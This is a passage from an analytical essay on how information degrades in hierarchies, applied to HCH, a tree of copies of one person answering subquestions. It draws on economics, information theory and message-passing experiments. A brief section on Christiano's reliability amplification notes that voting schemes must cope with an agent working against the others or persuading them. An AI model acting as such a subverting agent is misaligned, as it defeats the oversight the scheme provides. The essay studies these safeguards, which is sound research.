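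A neighbouring unit with the opposite mix of problems, most of them near 0, would have a best cutoff of 0.392. If both units adopt a common code, the best cutoff is ½, and each unit's engineer searches a range with an average width of 0.5. If the first unit had to use its neighbour's code, that average would be 0.574. If the first unit's salesman used his own code with the neighbour's engineer, who interpreted the words by the neighbour's code, the engineer would search the wrong range for 22% of the customers. In the terms used here, the width of the words causes compression loss, and confusion between the two cutoffs causes translation loss. For units that need both precision and cooperation, Crémer, Garicano and Prat propose a manager who knows both codes and translates.

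Copies of H would have little of this translation loss. But a new copy who has just received her subquestion won't know a special code for it, and learning one would take up part of her fifteen minutes. Without one, she has to rely on ordinary English, which isn't ideal for any particular subject because it has to cover all of them.

Free labour does help here. A hundred free engineers could each search a hundredth of the range, so the salesman's vagueness would not matter. This works only if an engineer can recognise the fault without knowing what the customer wanted. In the village hall example, a hundred copies could all have confirmed from the fire certificate that the hall holds 200 people, and none would have known to count seats at tables.

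### One person with all the facts

Some of the loss would remain even without messages. Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026), in *Getting the Picture*, model a person who has every relevant fact but can think about only a few at once. In their example, Mr Green has gained $400,000 on an asset and has to choose whether to sell it this year or next. His other income is $100,000 this year and $200,000 next year. The ordinary tax is 30% of this other income plus 15% of the gain. The minimum tax is 25% of the amount by which income and gain together exceed $100,000. Each year he pays whichever tax is larger.

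These facts imply that Mr Green would save $5,000 by waiting. If he sells this year, he pays $100,000 now and $60,000 next year. If he waits, he pays $30,000 now and $125,000 next year. Few people could see this from the list, because the answer depends on all of the facts together. Mr Green might notice that the ordinary rate on the gain is 15% in both years, conclude that the timing makes no difference, and sell now.

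Akerlof and colleagues also explain how Mr Green could do better. He can combine two or three facts into a new one, keep only the result, and continue from there, reaching conclusions that he could not see in one step. This is much the same idea as factored cognition, which means solving a problem in pieces, and it is a point in favour of HCH. But Mr Green needs the right intermediate ideas, such as "total tax over both years". If H asks one copy for the tax rate on the gain this year and another for the rate next year, both will correctly answer 15%, and H will still make Mr Green's mistake.

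When Mr Green makes the mistake alone, it is neither communication loss nor agency loss, because nobody else is involved. When two copies and H make it together, at least part of the loss is due to communication, because the split removed context that might have prevented the mistake.

In principle, a team could work out the best rules given all its costs of observing, remembering and communicating. Radner wrote in 1996 that research on teams had progressed slowly over the previous two decades, partly because the person designing the team could not do this even for simple models. People are uncertain about what follows from what they know, and he saw no generally accepted theory of how to deal with that uncertainty rationally. He quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought it "beyond our power to plan a picnic" by considering every possibility in advance. The team optimum is therefore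 an upper limit, and even people who share the same goals will normally fall short of it.

### Conflict over effort

In models with conflicting goals, the extra loss also depends on how much the people at the top can find out. Radner points out that an owner who told her employees exactly what to do in every case, and monitored them perfectly, would not need to care what they wanted. Owners cannot process that much information, so they have to leave decisions to their employees, which lets the employees pursue their own interests. Groves, writing on incentives in teams, similarly expects employees far down a hierarchy to follow their own goals, particularly when its leaders lack the information to monitor them.

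Calvo and Wellisz studied shirking in 1978. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, their study found that loss of control limits the size of a firm only under some kinds of supervision. Loss of control sets no limit if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them.

Suppose a supervisor has five subordinates and can watch one at a time. If they know when she is watching and work only then, each works a fifth of the time. If her boss also has five subordinates and she works only while being watched, each of her subordinates works a twenty-fifth of the time. Each new level multiplies the number of workers by five and divides each worker's effort by five, so the firm gets no more work done by growing.

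Now suppose subordinates can't tell when their supervisor is watching, and one who shirks has a one in five chance of being caught. He will work all day when a fifth of what he would lose by being caught is more than he gains by shirking, so the firm has to pay him enough to make the job worth keeping. It pays the same premium at every level, and supervisors who work all day don't give the people below them more chance to shirk. The firm bears the agency loss as higher wages, and the loss doesn't accumulate from one level to the next.

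Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result. They write that it needs "brave additional assumptions" and that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981. They are not neutral, since they conjecture that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable. The dispute has limited bearing on the present question, because if everyone wanted the work done, nobody would need supervision of either kind, and both the slack and the wage premium would disappear.

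Yingyi Qian combined the two approaches in 1994, in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*. Each person's effort multiplies the value of what comes down from the level above, so losses accumulate as in Williamson's formula. The firm sets wages and spans of control to get the effort it wants. In this model α is a level of effort. If people cared about the output as much as the owner does, they would work fully without being asked, and α would be 1. Williamson's α would still be below 1, because it mainly reflects garbled messages.

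### Conflict over contracts

A chain of self-interested people doesn't always lose more than a single self-interested person does. Suppose a new building is worth $1 million to a hospital. Only the builder knows what it will cost him, and any figure between zero and $1 million is equally likely. If he shared the hospital's goals, he would build at cost, and the hospital would gain $500,000 on average. If he wants to make a profit, the hospital's best offer is a fixed price of $500,000. He accepts half the time, so the hospital gains $250,000 on average.

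Now suppose the hospital deals with a middleman who knows no more about the cost than it does. The hospital's best option is to promise him $500,000 for the finished building. He then offers the builder $250,000, hoping to keep the rest. The builder accepts a quarter of the time, so the hospital's average gain falls to $125,000.

The hospital can eliminate the loss that the extra level adds. It could check what the middleman pays the builder and refund exactly that amount. Or it could charge the middleman $250,000 in advance for the right to the full $1 million on completion. He would then offer the builder $500,000, as the hospital itself would have done. This second arrangement requires him to sign before he learns anything about the cost and to be able to bear a loss. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein identified conditions of this kind, under which delegating contracts causes no loss,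 in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (1995). Under either arrangement, the hospital still loses $250,000 because the builder wants a profit.

This result doesn't carry over to communication loss, because messages and contracts in the model are free. If everyone can report everything to the centre for free, a fully centralised organisation does at least as well as any other, and there is no good reason to have a hierarchy. Van Zandt and Radner observe that economists in this line of research cite limits on information processing to justify delegation, but don't derive delegation from those limits.

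### Conflict over reports

When people have different goals, those goals affect how well they communicate. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek model self-interested division managers who send messages, with no direct effect on payoffs, to each other or to headquarters. As the need for coordination between divisions rises, the managers communicate better with each other and worse with headquarters.

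A worse channel can even improve the outcome. *Noisy Talk*, a 2007 paper by Blume, Board and Kawamura, showed this using a model based on Crawford–Sobel. If the head of the eye department now has a bias of $250,000, his reports are worthless, so the director always budgets $500,000 and her expected loss is 0.0833.

Suppose he can send her a note when the budget should be large and stay silent when it should be small, and that the hospital's internal mail loses one note in ten. If she hears nothing, either he meant "small" or his note got lost, so she budgets $250,000, far more than she would if she were certain he meant "small". That makes silence acceptable to him when the right budget is small. In equilibrium he stays silent when the right budget is below $167,000 and sends a note otherwise, and she budgets $583,000 when a note arrives. At the cutoff he would like $417,000, which is halfway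 between her two budgets. Her expected loss falls to 0.0625.

| Director's expected loss | No notes lost | One note in ten lost |
|---|---|---|
| Goals shared | 0.0208 | 0.0318 |
| Head of department biased by 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

The unreliable mail reduces the director's loss by a quarter when the goals conflict and increases it by half when they agree. Repairing the mail while the goals conflict would therefore make her worse off, so if we removed the message limit before aligning the goals, we would attribute a negative share of the loss to communication. Aligning the goals first gives a sensible answer. With one note in ten lost, about half of her loss would remain after the goals were aligned.

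*Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) examines longer chains of biased people. If nobody randomises, intermediaries can't improve on direct communication, and their order doesn't matter. When people do randomise, an intermediary can sometimes help, much as the bad mail did.

Intermediaries need not make things worse either. In the earlier example, the head of department has a bias of $50,000 and a form with two boxes, and he gets $200,000 for ticking "small" and $700,000 for ticking "large". Suppose the form then passes through nine deputies, each of whom could change the tick and would also like an extra $50,000. A deputy who sees "small" knows only that the right budget averages $200,000, so he would ideally like $250,000. He leaves the tick alone because $700,000 is much further from that than $200,000 is. He would do the same with any bias below $250,000. The director's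 loss is therefore 0.0233 whether the form is handed over once or ten times. All of the agency loss occurs when the head of department reduces his detailed knowledge to a tick, so Williamson's multiplication doesn't apply.

### Which losses are left

In these models, shared goals would remove shirking, supervisors' wage premiums, middlemen's markups and slanted reports. They would not give readers more time or supply what a writer left out of a message. Free labour would remove the payroll and much of the cost of searching, and identical members would rarely misread one another's words. The main remaining problems for a hierarchy of copies are that each copy can take in and combine only so much information, has to act on short messages about the rest, and has the same blind spots as the others.

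Conflict models that assume free and perfect messages can't show that the communication loss remaining under shared goals is small, because their assumptions exclude it. Dessein and Prat make the same distinction between two kinds of network model. In models of cheap talk in networks, communication costs nothing and the question is whether people want to reveal what they know. In models of attention, people would reveal everything if communication were free, and all the results come from its cost.

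A model by Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat comes closest to varying goals while holding the difficulty of communication fixed. People choose how much effort to put into speaking and listening, then act on what they learn. An early version of the paper solved the model for selfish members, for a team, and for people who communicate as a team but act selfishly. Dessein and Prat report that the solutions were qualitatively similar. The similarity is in who listens to whom rather than in the size of the loss, but it would be surprising if conflicting goals caused the whole problem.

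These results don't show how fast the remaining loss grows with depth. The nine deputies added nothing to the loss because each of them could pass on a tick without error. For the same reason, a tree that adds up a million numbers through twenty levels of handovers loses no information. If the copies have to reword what they have read at every level, or if each handover has some chance of error, the loss may build up even though they are all honest.

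## Information theory on chains and trees of honest messengers

Engineers developed information theory to find out how much of a signal can get through a noisy wire. Because a wire has no goals, the theory covers only communication loss, and its limits apply even to people who are honest and reason perfectly.

The basic result for a hierarchy is the data-processing inequality. Let X be what the chief executive of the hospital group wants, Y the memo that reaches the hospital's director, and Z the instruction he writes for the head of the eye department. If everything he knows about X comes from the memo, then

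I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Here I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question with two equally likely answers. The inequality means that the head of department can't learn more about the chief executive's wishes from the director's instruction than she could from the memo, however well the director writes. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, compares information to a physical quantity that processing can destroy but not create. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, describe the inequality as the standard way to prove that something is impossible.

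A relay can still be useful. The director can cut a ten-page memo to one page and lose nothing if the nine pages he drops have no bearing on X. The subtotals in Radner's model work this way. The inequality also applies only if the memo is the director's only source on X. A director who had lunch with the chief executive yesterday has a second source, and may well write an instruction that is better than the memo.

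### Ten relays

The simplest message is a yes or a no. Suppose each relay passes it on but accidentally flips it with probability ε. If the message is right with probability p before a relay, it is right afterwards with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Subtracting ½ gives (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so each relay shrinks the advantage over guessing by the same factor. After n relays the accuracy is

(1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)/2.

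With ε = 0.05 and ten relays, the final message is correct about 67% of the time. The first relay reduces the one bit of information to 0.71 bits, and only 0.09 bits remain after the tenth. The 5% error rate is illustrative, but experiments have measured error rates for people and language models.

Williamson's rule would raise 0.95 to the tenth power and give 60%. The difference comes from messages that were flipped by an even number of relays and so ended up correct by accident. This is common when the message is a yes or a no, and rare when it could have a thousand values. If we measure control by the advantage over guessing, his rule is exact, with α = 1 − 2ε.

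Errors often go one way more than the other. Suppose each relay misreads 10% of bad news as good and 2% of good news as bad, perhaps because a tired reader is more likely to miss the word "not" than to imagine it. After ten relays, the person at the top hears good news 88% of the time when things are going well and 60% of the time when they aren't. In a very long chain, she hears good news 83% of the time in either case, so she can end up in one of Boulding's "purely imaginary worlds" without anyone flattering her. Sun proves that, in general, what comes out of a long chain depends only on the error rates and not on what went in.

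### Correcting errors on the way

Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that control loss need not limit the size of an organisation. In their model, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn present it, the message is a number, and each level receives ρ times the number that the level above sent, plus a random error. Marris and Mueller thought that effective monitoring could make ρ less than 1, so that an organisation could grow forever without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy would then have to be more faithful than its original, which no amount of monitoring can achieve. They also think it illogical to say, as Marris and Mueller do, that errors grow in proportion to the length of the chain.

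This last criticism seems too strong to me. Multiplication suits an order that arrives either intact or garbled, but not a budget figure. If each of nine managers misstates the figure by an independent amount with a standard deviation of $10,000, the variances add, and the final figure has a standard deviation of $30,000. The variance grows in proportion to the length of the chain, as Marris and Mueller said.

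The dispute about ρ depends on what it multiplies. If ρ multiplies the message's deviation from its average, each manager moves the figure towards the usual one. Errors stay bounded, as they would if a manager always repeated last year's budget, but only because the instruction gradually disappears. If ρ multiplies the accumulated error, each manager removes part of that error, and the organisation could grow without limit. But by the data-processing inequality, no manager can do this using the message alone.

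A manager can correct an error in a message only if he has another version of it (redundancy) or already has relevant knowledge. A booking clerk who reads that eye appointments should last 200 minutes will probably book 20, because she knows how long an eye test takes.

Monitoring can provide the redundancy. If each relay has a one in ten chance of phoning the top and hearing the original message correctly, accuracy after ten relays rises from 67% to 79%, and it never drops below 76%, however long the chain. So Marris and Mueller could be right if monitoring means checking with the source, but their critics are right if it just means rereading the same memo.

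The drawback is that someone has to answer the calls. With a span of five and ten handovers, the top would get almost a million from the lowest level alone. HCH avoids this load because any copy can open a pointer to the original question without taking up another copy's time.

### Repeating the message

Repetition is the simplest form of redundancy. If a relay receives three versions of a yes/no message, each wrong with probability p independently of the others, and goes with the majority, the chance of an error is

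3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.05 this is 0.7%. If the relays do this at each of ten handovers, the final accuracy is 93%.

Accuracy depends on where the correction happens. Three separate chains of ten relays, with a vote only at the end, use the same number of messages but are only 75% accurate, because each chain accumulates errors before anyone compares them. Organisations use redundancy too. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* describes simulations, based on Williamson's model, of dual hierarchies, mentoring and closer ties between superior and subordinate in organisations with three to eleven levels.

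Three repetitions slow the loss but don't stop it. Longer chains need surprisingly little extra redundancy. *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying* (Ling and Scarlett, 2021) gives a procedure for sending one bit over any number of noisy links with a small chance of error, in a time that grows in proportion to the number of links. For k bits over m links, the time grows with m + k. *Maxflow-Based Bounds for Low-Rate Information Propagation over Noisy Networks* (2023) cites an older and more general result by Schulman and Rajagopalan, a method for converting any procedure designed for perfect links into one that works over noisy links. Nobody knows the best possible speed for the simple chain.

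In these results, the relays reason perfectly and each transmission has an independent chance of arriving correctly. That describes a bad phone line, but not most misunderstandings. If the clinic manager thinks "waiting times" means minutes in the waiting room, repeating the phrase in three emails won't correct her. The director would do better to ask her what she plans to change.

### What copies already know

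In information theory, the past that copies share is side information, meaning something the receiver knows before the message arrives. Let X be a quantity that the writer wants to convey, such as how much she thinks a couple should pay for a better caterer, and let Y be the background that writer and reader share. If X has a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the smallest average squared error that a message of R bits can leave is

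Var(X|Y) · 2^(−2R),

where Var(X|Y) is the variance that remains once the reader knows Y. Strictly, the formula applies to many such quantities encoded together, and a single one does somewhat worse.

Suppose X has a variance of 1, and knowing the background Y reduces it to 0.25. After a one-bit message, the remaining error is 0.25 for a stranger who lacks the background and 0.0625 for a copy who has it. The stranger would need a second bit to match the copy. In this example, the background replaces exactly one bit at any message length, so it helps most when messages are very short.

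But the copy's remaining uncertainty is about whatever the writer has learned since the tree started. Perhaps the writer has just read a letter in which the couple explain that the bride's father is paying. The letter isn't part of Y, so a copy who hasn't read it knows no more about it than a stranger does. If the new material had a variance of 1 instead of 0.25, and the old part stayed at 0.75, a one-bit message would leave the stranger with an error of 0.44 and the copy with 0.25. The copy's error would be a little over half of the stranger's, up from a quarter. If the message were entirely about new material, the copy would have no advantage.

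This is the compression loss that remains among copies. It could well get worse deeper in the tree, where a copy needs to know what another copy learned a few minutes ago more often than what they both remember from before they were copied.

### Votes among copies

Copies also lose some of the benefit of redundancy. The majority rule cuts a 5% error to 0.7% only if the three answers are independent. Suppose instead that the three copies are always all right or all wrong on half of the questions, and err independently on the other half. The majority is then wrong 2.9% of the time (½ × 5% + ½ × 0.7%). More copies can reduce this to 2.5% but no further.

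Copies that sometimes disagree can also share a weakness. Suppose one question in twenty is misleading, and each copy gets misleading questions wrong 60% of the time and other questions wrong about 2% of the time, for an overall error rate of 5%. A majority vote among three copies reduces the error rate to 3.4%. But with a very large number of copies, the rate returns to 5%, because most copies get each misleading question wrong, so the majority is wrong on all of them.

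| Error rate of the majority | One copy | Three copies | Five copies | Very many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Half of the errors common to all | 5% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| One question in twenty misleading | 5% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 5% |

So far the votes have been counted perfectly by someone who never errs. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped this assumption when he asked whether a reliable computer could consist of unreliable parts. If the part that takes the majority itself errs with probability ε, the overall error is

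ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

Sun shows that for ε of one sixth or more, three inputs can never improve on one. Below that, the vote can stop errors from building up. If the copy who combines three answers errs 5% of the time, and the tree repeats this at every level, the error rate settles just below 6%, however many levels there are. Without voting, it would approach 50%. If half the errors are shared, as in the table, it would settle at about 13%, still much better than guessing. Each level triples the number of copies, to 59,049 after ten levels, so the method suits places where labour is free.

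Evans and Schulman found a limit that applies to any arrangement of noisy parts, including votes. A part with error rate ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information it receives about any one input, and only more paths can compensate for the loss. If each part takes k inputs, reliable computation on a large scale requires k(1 − 2ε)² to be greater than 1. For three inputs, this means an error rate below 21%. The computation must also be deeper than a noiseless one. By Sun's formula, the extra depth is about 24% for three inputs and a 5% error rate.

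### From one root to many leaves

The same expression determines whether an instruction can survive on its way down a tree. Suppose the person at the top, the root, tells b subordinates "yes" or "no". Each mishears with probability ε and tells b more, and so on. An observer then looks at what everyone at the bottom heard and tries to work out the original message. However deep the tree is, she can do better than guess by a margin that doesn't vanish if and only if

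b(1 − 2ε)² > 1.

A rough calculation shows why. After n levels there are bⁿ people at the bottom, and each leans towards the right answer by (1 − 2ε)ⁿ. Their total lean is bⁿ(1 − 2ε)ⁿ, while the random scatter in their answers would be about the square root of bⁿ if the answers were independent. The lean outgrows the scatter when b(1 − 2ε)² is above 1. The answers aren't independent, because people who share a manager also share his mistakes, but the exact proof gives the same threshold.

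*The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) reports that this threshold had been known since 1995 for errors equally likely in both directions, and extends it to errors slightly more likely in one direction. Messages with more possible values can be recovered at higher error rates than this threshold allows. *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (2020) cites a proof that the threshold is never the true limit when there are five or more possible values. *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (2026) notes that recovery is always possible above the threshold and sometimes possible below it.

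A chain has b = 1, so any error rate between 0 and 1 eventually destroys the message. A tree in which everyone has two subordinates preserves it if the error rate is below 14.6%, and one with five subordinates each preserves it below 27.6%. Even then, some errors remain, because branching further down can't undo mistakes in the first handover. If the root has two subordinates who each mishear 5% of the time, an observer who knew what both heard would still be wrong 5% of the time, because she has to guess when they disagree. With five subordinates, this falls to 0.1%.

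What the observer could work out is of little help to most organisations. In a tree with ten handovers, two subordinates each and ε = 0.05, there are 1,024 people at the bottom, and about a third of them do the opposite of what the top wanted. Surveying all of them would reveal the original instruction much more reliably than asking any one of them, but each person acts only on the version they received. In HCH, too, a copy at the bottom answers the subquestion she received, and she has no way of knowing if most of the other copies at her level received the opposite one.

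### A chief with many honest reporters

Information can also start out scattered at the bottom. In 1996 Berger and colleagues modeled this in *The CEO problem*. A chief executive wants to know something that she can't observe. Many agents each observe it with independent errors and report to her honestly. They can't confer first, and she can take in only a limited number of bits in total.

If the agents could confer, enough of them could average out their errors almost completely and send their superior one short, accurate report. If they can't confer, even infinitely many agents can't make her error arbitrarily small at any finite number of bits per second.

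Atalik, Köse and Gastpar (2022), in *The Price of Distributed*, survey how many extra bits the isolation costs. For a normally distributed quantity with variance σ², impressions with error variance w, and a very large number of agents, the cost of reducing her average squared error to D is

(w/2)(1/D − 1/σ²),

in natural units, each worth 1.44 bits. Let both variances be 1. To reduce her error to 0.1, agents who have conferred need to send 1.7 bits in total, while isolated agents need 8.2. To reduce it to 0.01, the figures are 3.3 and 75. The conferring agents need a fixed number of extra bits for each tenfold improvement, whereas the isolated ones eventually need ten times as many bits. An isolated agent can't tell which part of his impression is error, so he spends some of his bits describing his own mistake.

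H is in a similar position. She has fifteen minutes to read the answers to her subquestions, and the copies who wrote them haven't spoken to one another. But she can ask other copies to read the answers in small batches and merge them, so that only a short report reaches her. This is a good reason to have middle managers even when everyone is honest, and because labour is free, she can have as many as she likes. The managers also have limited time to read and write, so each merger loses some information, and merging doesn't remove errors that all the copies share.

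### Reliability amplification

Christiano recognised in 2016 that a tree of this kind could multiply mistakes. If each decision goes wrong 1% of the time and a task needs ten correct decisions, the task goes wrong about 10% of the time. Building larger tasks out of these in the same way would soon make failure almost certain. He called the problem of making a process that usually works succeed much more often "reliability amplification".

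His proposal resembles a majority vote. Three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and then each votes for all the proposals they approve of. The procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If two good agents can always recognise each other's proposals as good, the error rate falls from ε to something proportional to ε². The failures he considers include an agent working against the others, which would be agency loss, but the arithmetic is the same for honest mistakes.

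He also explained that this is harder than correcting errors in a computer, because three sensible copies of H may plan three different weddings, while three working computers produce the same number. If the vote chooses the plan with a marquee and the copy who proposed it then makes a mistake, the other two can't take over unless she has explained the rest of her plan to them. Discussion also uses up time that each copy could have spent thinking. And a much cleverer agent who had gone wrong could persuade the other two, so the method needs agents of similar ability, a condition that copies meet better than any other group.

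The method works only if voting removes more errors than the larger task adds. Suppose a larger task multiplies the error rate by ten, and a majority vote of three then reduces the resulting rate p to about 3p². The tree becomes more reliable as it grows only if the initial error rate is below about one in 300. An initial rate of 0.1% rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%. An initial rate of 1% rises to 10% and falls only to about 3%, and the next round makes it worse.

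If the copies share errors, there may be no such threshold. The larger task multiplies the error rate by ten, and if half of the failures are common to all three copies, the vote can at best halve it again. The tree then becomes less reliable with every round, however reliable the copies were at first. The vote can offset the tenfold increase only if fewer than one in ten failures is common to all the copies.

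## Experiments in which people try to pass a message on faithfully

Information theory takes the error rate of each handover as given, but psychologists and economists have measured it by asking people to pass on a message as accurately as they can. These participants gain nothing by slanting the message, and some of them earn more if they get it right, so most of the loss is communication loss. Some may still be agency loss, because participants who want to finish quickly have a goal of their own.

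### Bartlett's chains

Bartlett, whose work Williamson cited, described his chains in *Remembering* (1932). In the best-known one, a participant read a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts" twice, wrote it down from memory after fifteen to thirty minutes, and passed his version to the next person. The story became shorter and more conventional as it went down the chain. Participants replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones and dropped much of what seemed strange to them, including most of the supernatural parts.

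Bartlett did not press his participants to be accurate. In *Some Experiments Relating to Bartlett's Theory of Remembering*, Gauld and Stephenson (1967) strictly instructed people recalling the same story to be exact, and almost half of the usual errors disappeared. They tested individuals rather than chains, but it seems many of Bartlett's participants were trying to tell a good story rather than a faithful one. Since clearer instructions were enough to reduce the errors, this part of the loss was largely a misunderstanding about the task.

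The remaining errors have a pattern. Kashima (2000) found that details that fit a stereotype outlast those that contradict it, and Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006) found that gossip survives a chain better than other material. Xu and Griffiths (2010) offered a general explanation in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*. If people fill gaps in their memory with what they expect, each version moves a little closer to those expectations, and the end of a long chain reflects only them. In one of their experiments, participants learned what sizes of fish to expect and then reproduced fish sizes along a chain. The reproductions drifted towards the average they had learned.

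The copies in a tree all have the same expectations, so a message that they reword many times would probably drift towards what H believed at the start. No copy would notice, because each version would seem more plausible to her than the last.

### One handover

These chains are hard to convert into a figure comparable with α, because nobody knows how much each lost detail would have mattered to a reader. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, solved this by measuring what listeners believed after hearing a message, in online experiments with over 5,000 participants.

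In the main experiment, 540 people each listened to two forecasts, each about a minute long. One was about house prices in an American city and the other about the revenue of an American retailer. They then recorded a voice message about each. Another 1,510 people heard either an original forecast or someone's retelling of it, then said what they thought the forecaster had predicted and how likely he was to be roughly right.

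The researchers varied the forecast's level (whether it predicted a rise or a fall) and its reliability. In some recordings, the reliable and unreliable versions differed only in expressions of confidence, such as "definitely" or "possibly". In others, the unreliable forecaster also stumbled over his words, cited poor sources and admitted that he had no credentials.

One in ten speakers could win $20. Speakers had the best chance of winning if their messages changed listeners' beliefs by the same amount as the original did. To explain this rule simply, the researchers told speakers to pass on anything that might affect how people changed their beliefs. Only speakers who passed a test on the rule could take part.

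Listeners to the originals placed the prediction 1.37 standard deviations higher when the forecaster had predicted a rise than when he had predicted a fall. Among listeners to the retellings, this gap was 0.88. Graeber and colleagues report a loss of 34%, though these figures imply nearly 36%. For reliability, the gap fell from 1.18 standard deviations to 0.12, a loss of 90% (91% in some of their summaries). When Graeber, Noy and Roth registered the experiments as *Lost in Transmission* (2023), they predicted that retelling would distort reliability more than level.

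Around nine in ten retellings mentioned the level, but only 30 to 45% included any sign of reliability, depending on the coder. Lack of room does not explain this. Messages averaged 114 words, about half the length of the original, but even among those of 200 to 300 words, only a fifth contained a sign of reliability according to all the coders. The longer messages mostly gave more of the forecaster's arguments. Messages that left out reliability entirely account for only 30 to 50% of the difference between the two losses. The rest came from messages that kept one sign of reliability and dropped others.

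After the retelling, reliable forecasts seemed less reliable and unreliable ones seemed more reliable, by about the same amount, so hearing a story second-hand did not make listeners more sceptical overall. Listeners to the originals changed their beliefs twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while listeners to the retellings changed theirs by almost the same amount after either.

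This is a serious problem for anyone who has to combine several answers. Suppose H gets two independent estimates of what a wedding dinner will cost: a caterer's quotation, with a typical error of $1,000, and a guess on a web forum, with a typical error of $3,000. If she knows which is which, she should give the quotation nine times as much weight, and the typical error of her combined estimate is about $950. If the copies who found the figures pass on only the figures, the best she can do is average them, and her typical error rises to about $1,580, which is worse than if she had used the quotation alone.

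### Pay, memory and reminders

Graeber and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between the two losses. Perhaps a rise or a fall is simply easier to repeat than a shade of confidence. So in one experiment the forecaster also gave numbers, such as a fall of 8% and a confidence of either 90% or 10%. Speakers now lost only 13% of the level, but still lost 89% of the reliability. (The first figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 16 points.)

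On average, speakers thought reliability mattered almost as much as the level. When the researchers asked how much passing on each kind of information raised their chance of the bonus, the average answers were 68% for reliability and 71% for the level. The researchers then changed the pay so that speakers could win $20 if other participants gave their messages an average score of at least 8 out of 10 for how well they conveyed the originals. Half the speakers knew that the scorers would rate level and reliability separately and that both counted equally.

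The paper puts the losses under this explicit, equal pay at about 30% of the level and 70% of the reliability, but those figures combine both halves of the experiment. Speakers who knew about the separate ratings lost 40% of the level and 65% of the reliability.

| What speakers heard and what the researchers paid for | Loss of level | Loss of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts in words, pay for moving beliefs as the original did | 34% | 91% |
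| The same pay, forecasts that include numbers | 13% | 89% |
| Forecasts in words, pay for conveying the content in general | 32% | 73% |
| Forecasts in words, equal pay for level and reliability | 40% | 65% |
| The same equal pay, with reminders on the screen | 53% | 39% |

Speakers also did not find reliability harder to convey. In a smaller experiment, 97 people chose which of the two they wanted to be paid for, and 62% chose reliability. Nearly all of the 97 passed on the one they chose.

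The speakers hadn't forgotten the information about reliability either. After recording their messages, the speakers in the main experiment answered the same questions as the listeners, and their answers about reliability were as good as those of people who had just heard the original. Compared with what the speakers believed, their messages lost only 7% of the level but 87% of the reliability. This suggests that most of the loss of level happened before they spoke, perhaps because they had missed or forgotten part of the forecast. Almost all the loss of reliability happened when they put what they knew into words, which makes it an unusually clear case of compression loss.

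Reminding speakers of the rules did make a difference. The researchers kept the equal pay, added more questions about the rules, made speakers tick a box for each thing they had to convey, and displayed the rule in large red letters during recording. Nearly 80% of messages then mentioned reliability, and its loss fell to 39%. Speakers earned no more for mentioning reliability than before, and they had already known that it counted, so the most likely explanation is that it had not come to mind while they were speaking.

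The same reminders raised the loss of level from 40% to 53%. This offset much of the improvement in the other loss, so the average of the two fell only from 52% to 46%. Someone who has to remember, select and speak at the same time has limited attention for each task, and so would a copy of H.

### How far the goals were shared

The experiment is more useful for explaining the difference between the two losses than for measuring communication loss as a whole. A speaker's bonus was worth at most $2 on average, so some participants may have made less effort, which would be agency loss. Laziness could explain part of the 34%, but it can hardly explain why people wrote 200 words about the forecaster's arguments without mentioning that he was guessing.

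Graeber, Noy and Roth registered a further experiment, *Transmission* (2026), that comes closer to a team in the economists' sense. In the plan, *Additional Information*, a listener divides $100 among three bets on a company's earnings, and the winning bet pays double. The researchers carry out one in a hundred of these decisions and pay the resulting amount to both the speaker and the listener. The speaker therefore gains when the listener bets well, but only the speaker has to spend time recording a careful message.

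The researchers completed this experiment in December 2025. The newest version of the paper, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026), *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information*, adds that retelling makes listeners' decisions substantially less efficient, a finding that probably comes from the betting task. It also describes the loss of reliability as "more than twice" the loss of the claim, where the 2025 version had "about three times". The lower figure fits the range of experiments better, since the ratio is 2.7 in the main experiment, 2.1 when the two kinds of pay for conveying content are pooled, and 1.6 with explicit, equal pay alone.

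### Asking how sure someone is

If reliability gets lost because nobody thinks of it, the person asking the question may be able to help by also asking how reliable the answer is. People seldom do this in ordinary conversation. Graeber and colleagues used a language model to find 70,974 questions in recordings of everyday British speech, and only 102 of them asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Of 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only at second hand, two asked this.

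Milder prompts also help. When a question contained a word such as "maybe" or "definitely", the answer was ten percentage points more likely to contain one too. That is only a correlation, but in a randomised version in the forecasting experiment, speakers mentioned a forecast's reliability more often if the other, unrelated forecast they had heard contained words of confidence or doubt.

The researchers suggest that people also struggle to recall how reliable a claim is because speakers express reliability in such similar ways. "I'm fairly sure" could appear in any conversation, unlike an argument about building permits. In the British recordings, phrases about reliability were about 40% more similar to one another than phrases about the substance were.

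H could therefore end every subquestion with "How sure are you, and how do you know?" This would add only a few words and might preserve much of what speakers in the main experiment lost. But H has to think of it before the tree starts, or a copy has to think of it later and tell the others. If H doesn't habitually ask about certainty, none of her copies does either. The copies would also have to leave room for the answer, and people in the experiment who included reliability said less about the forecast itself.

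### Several handovers

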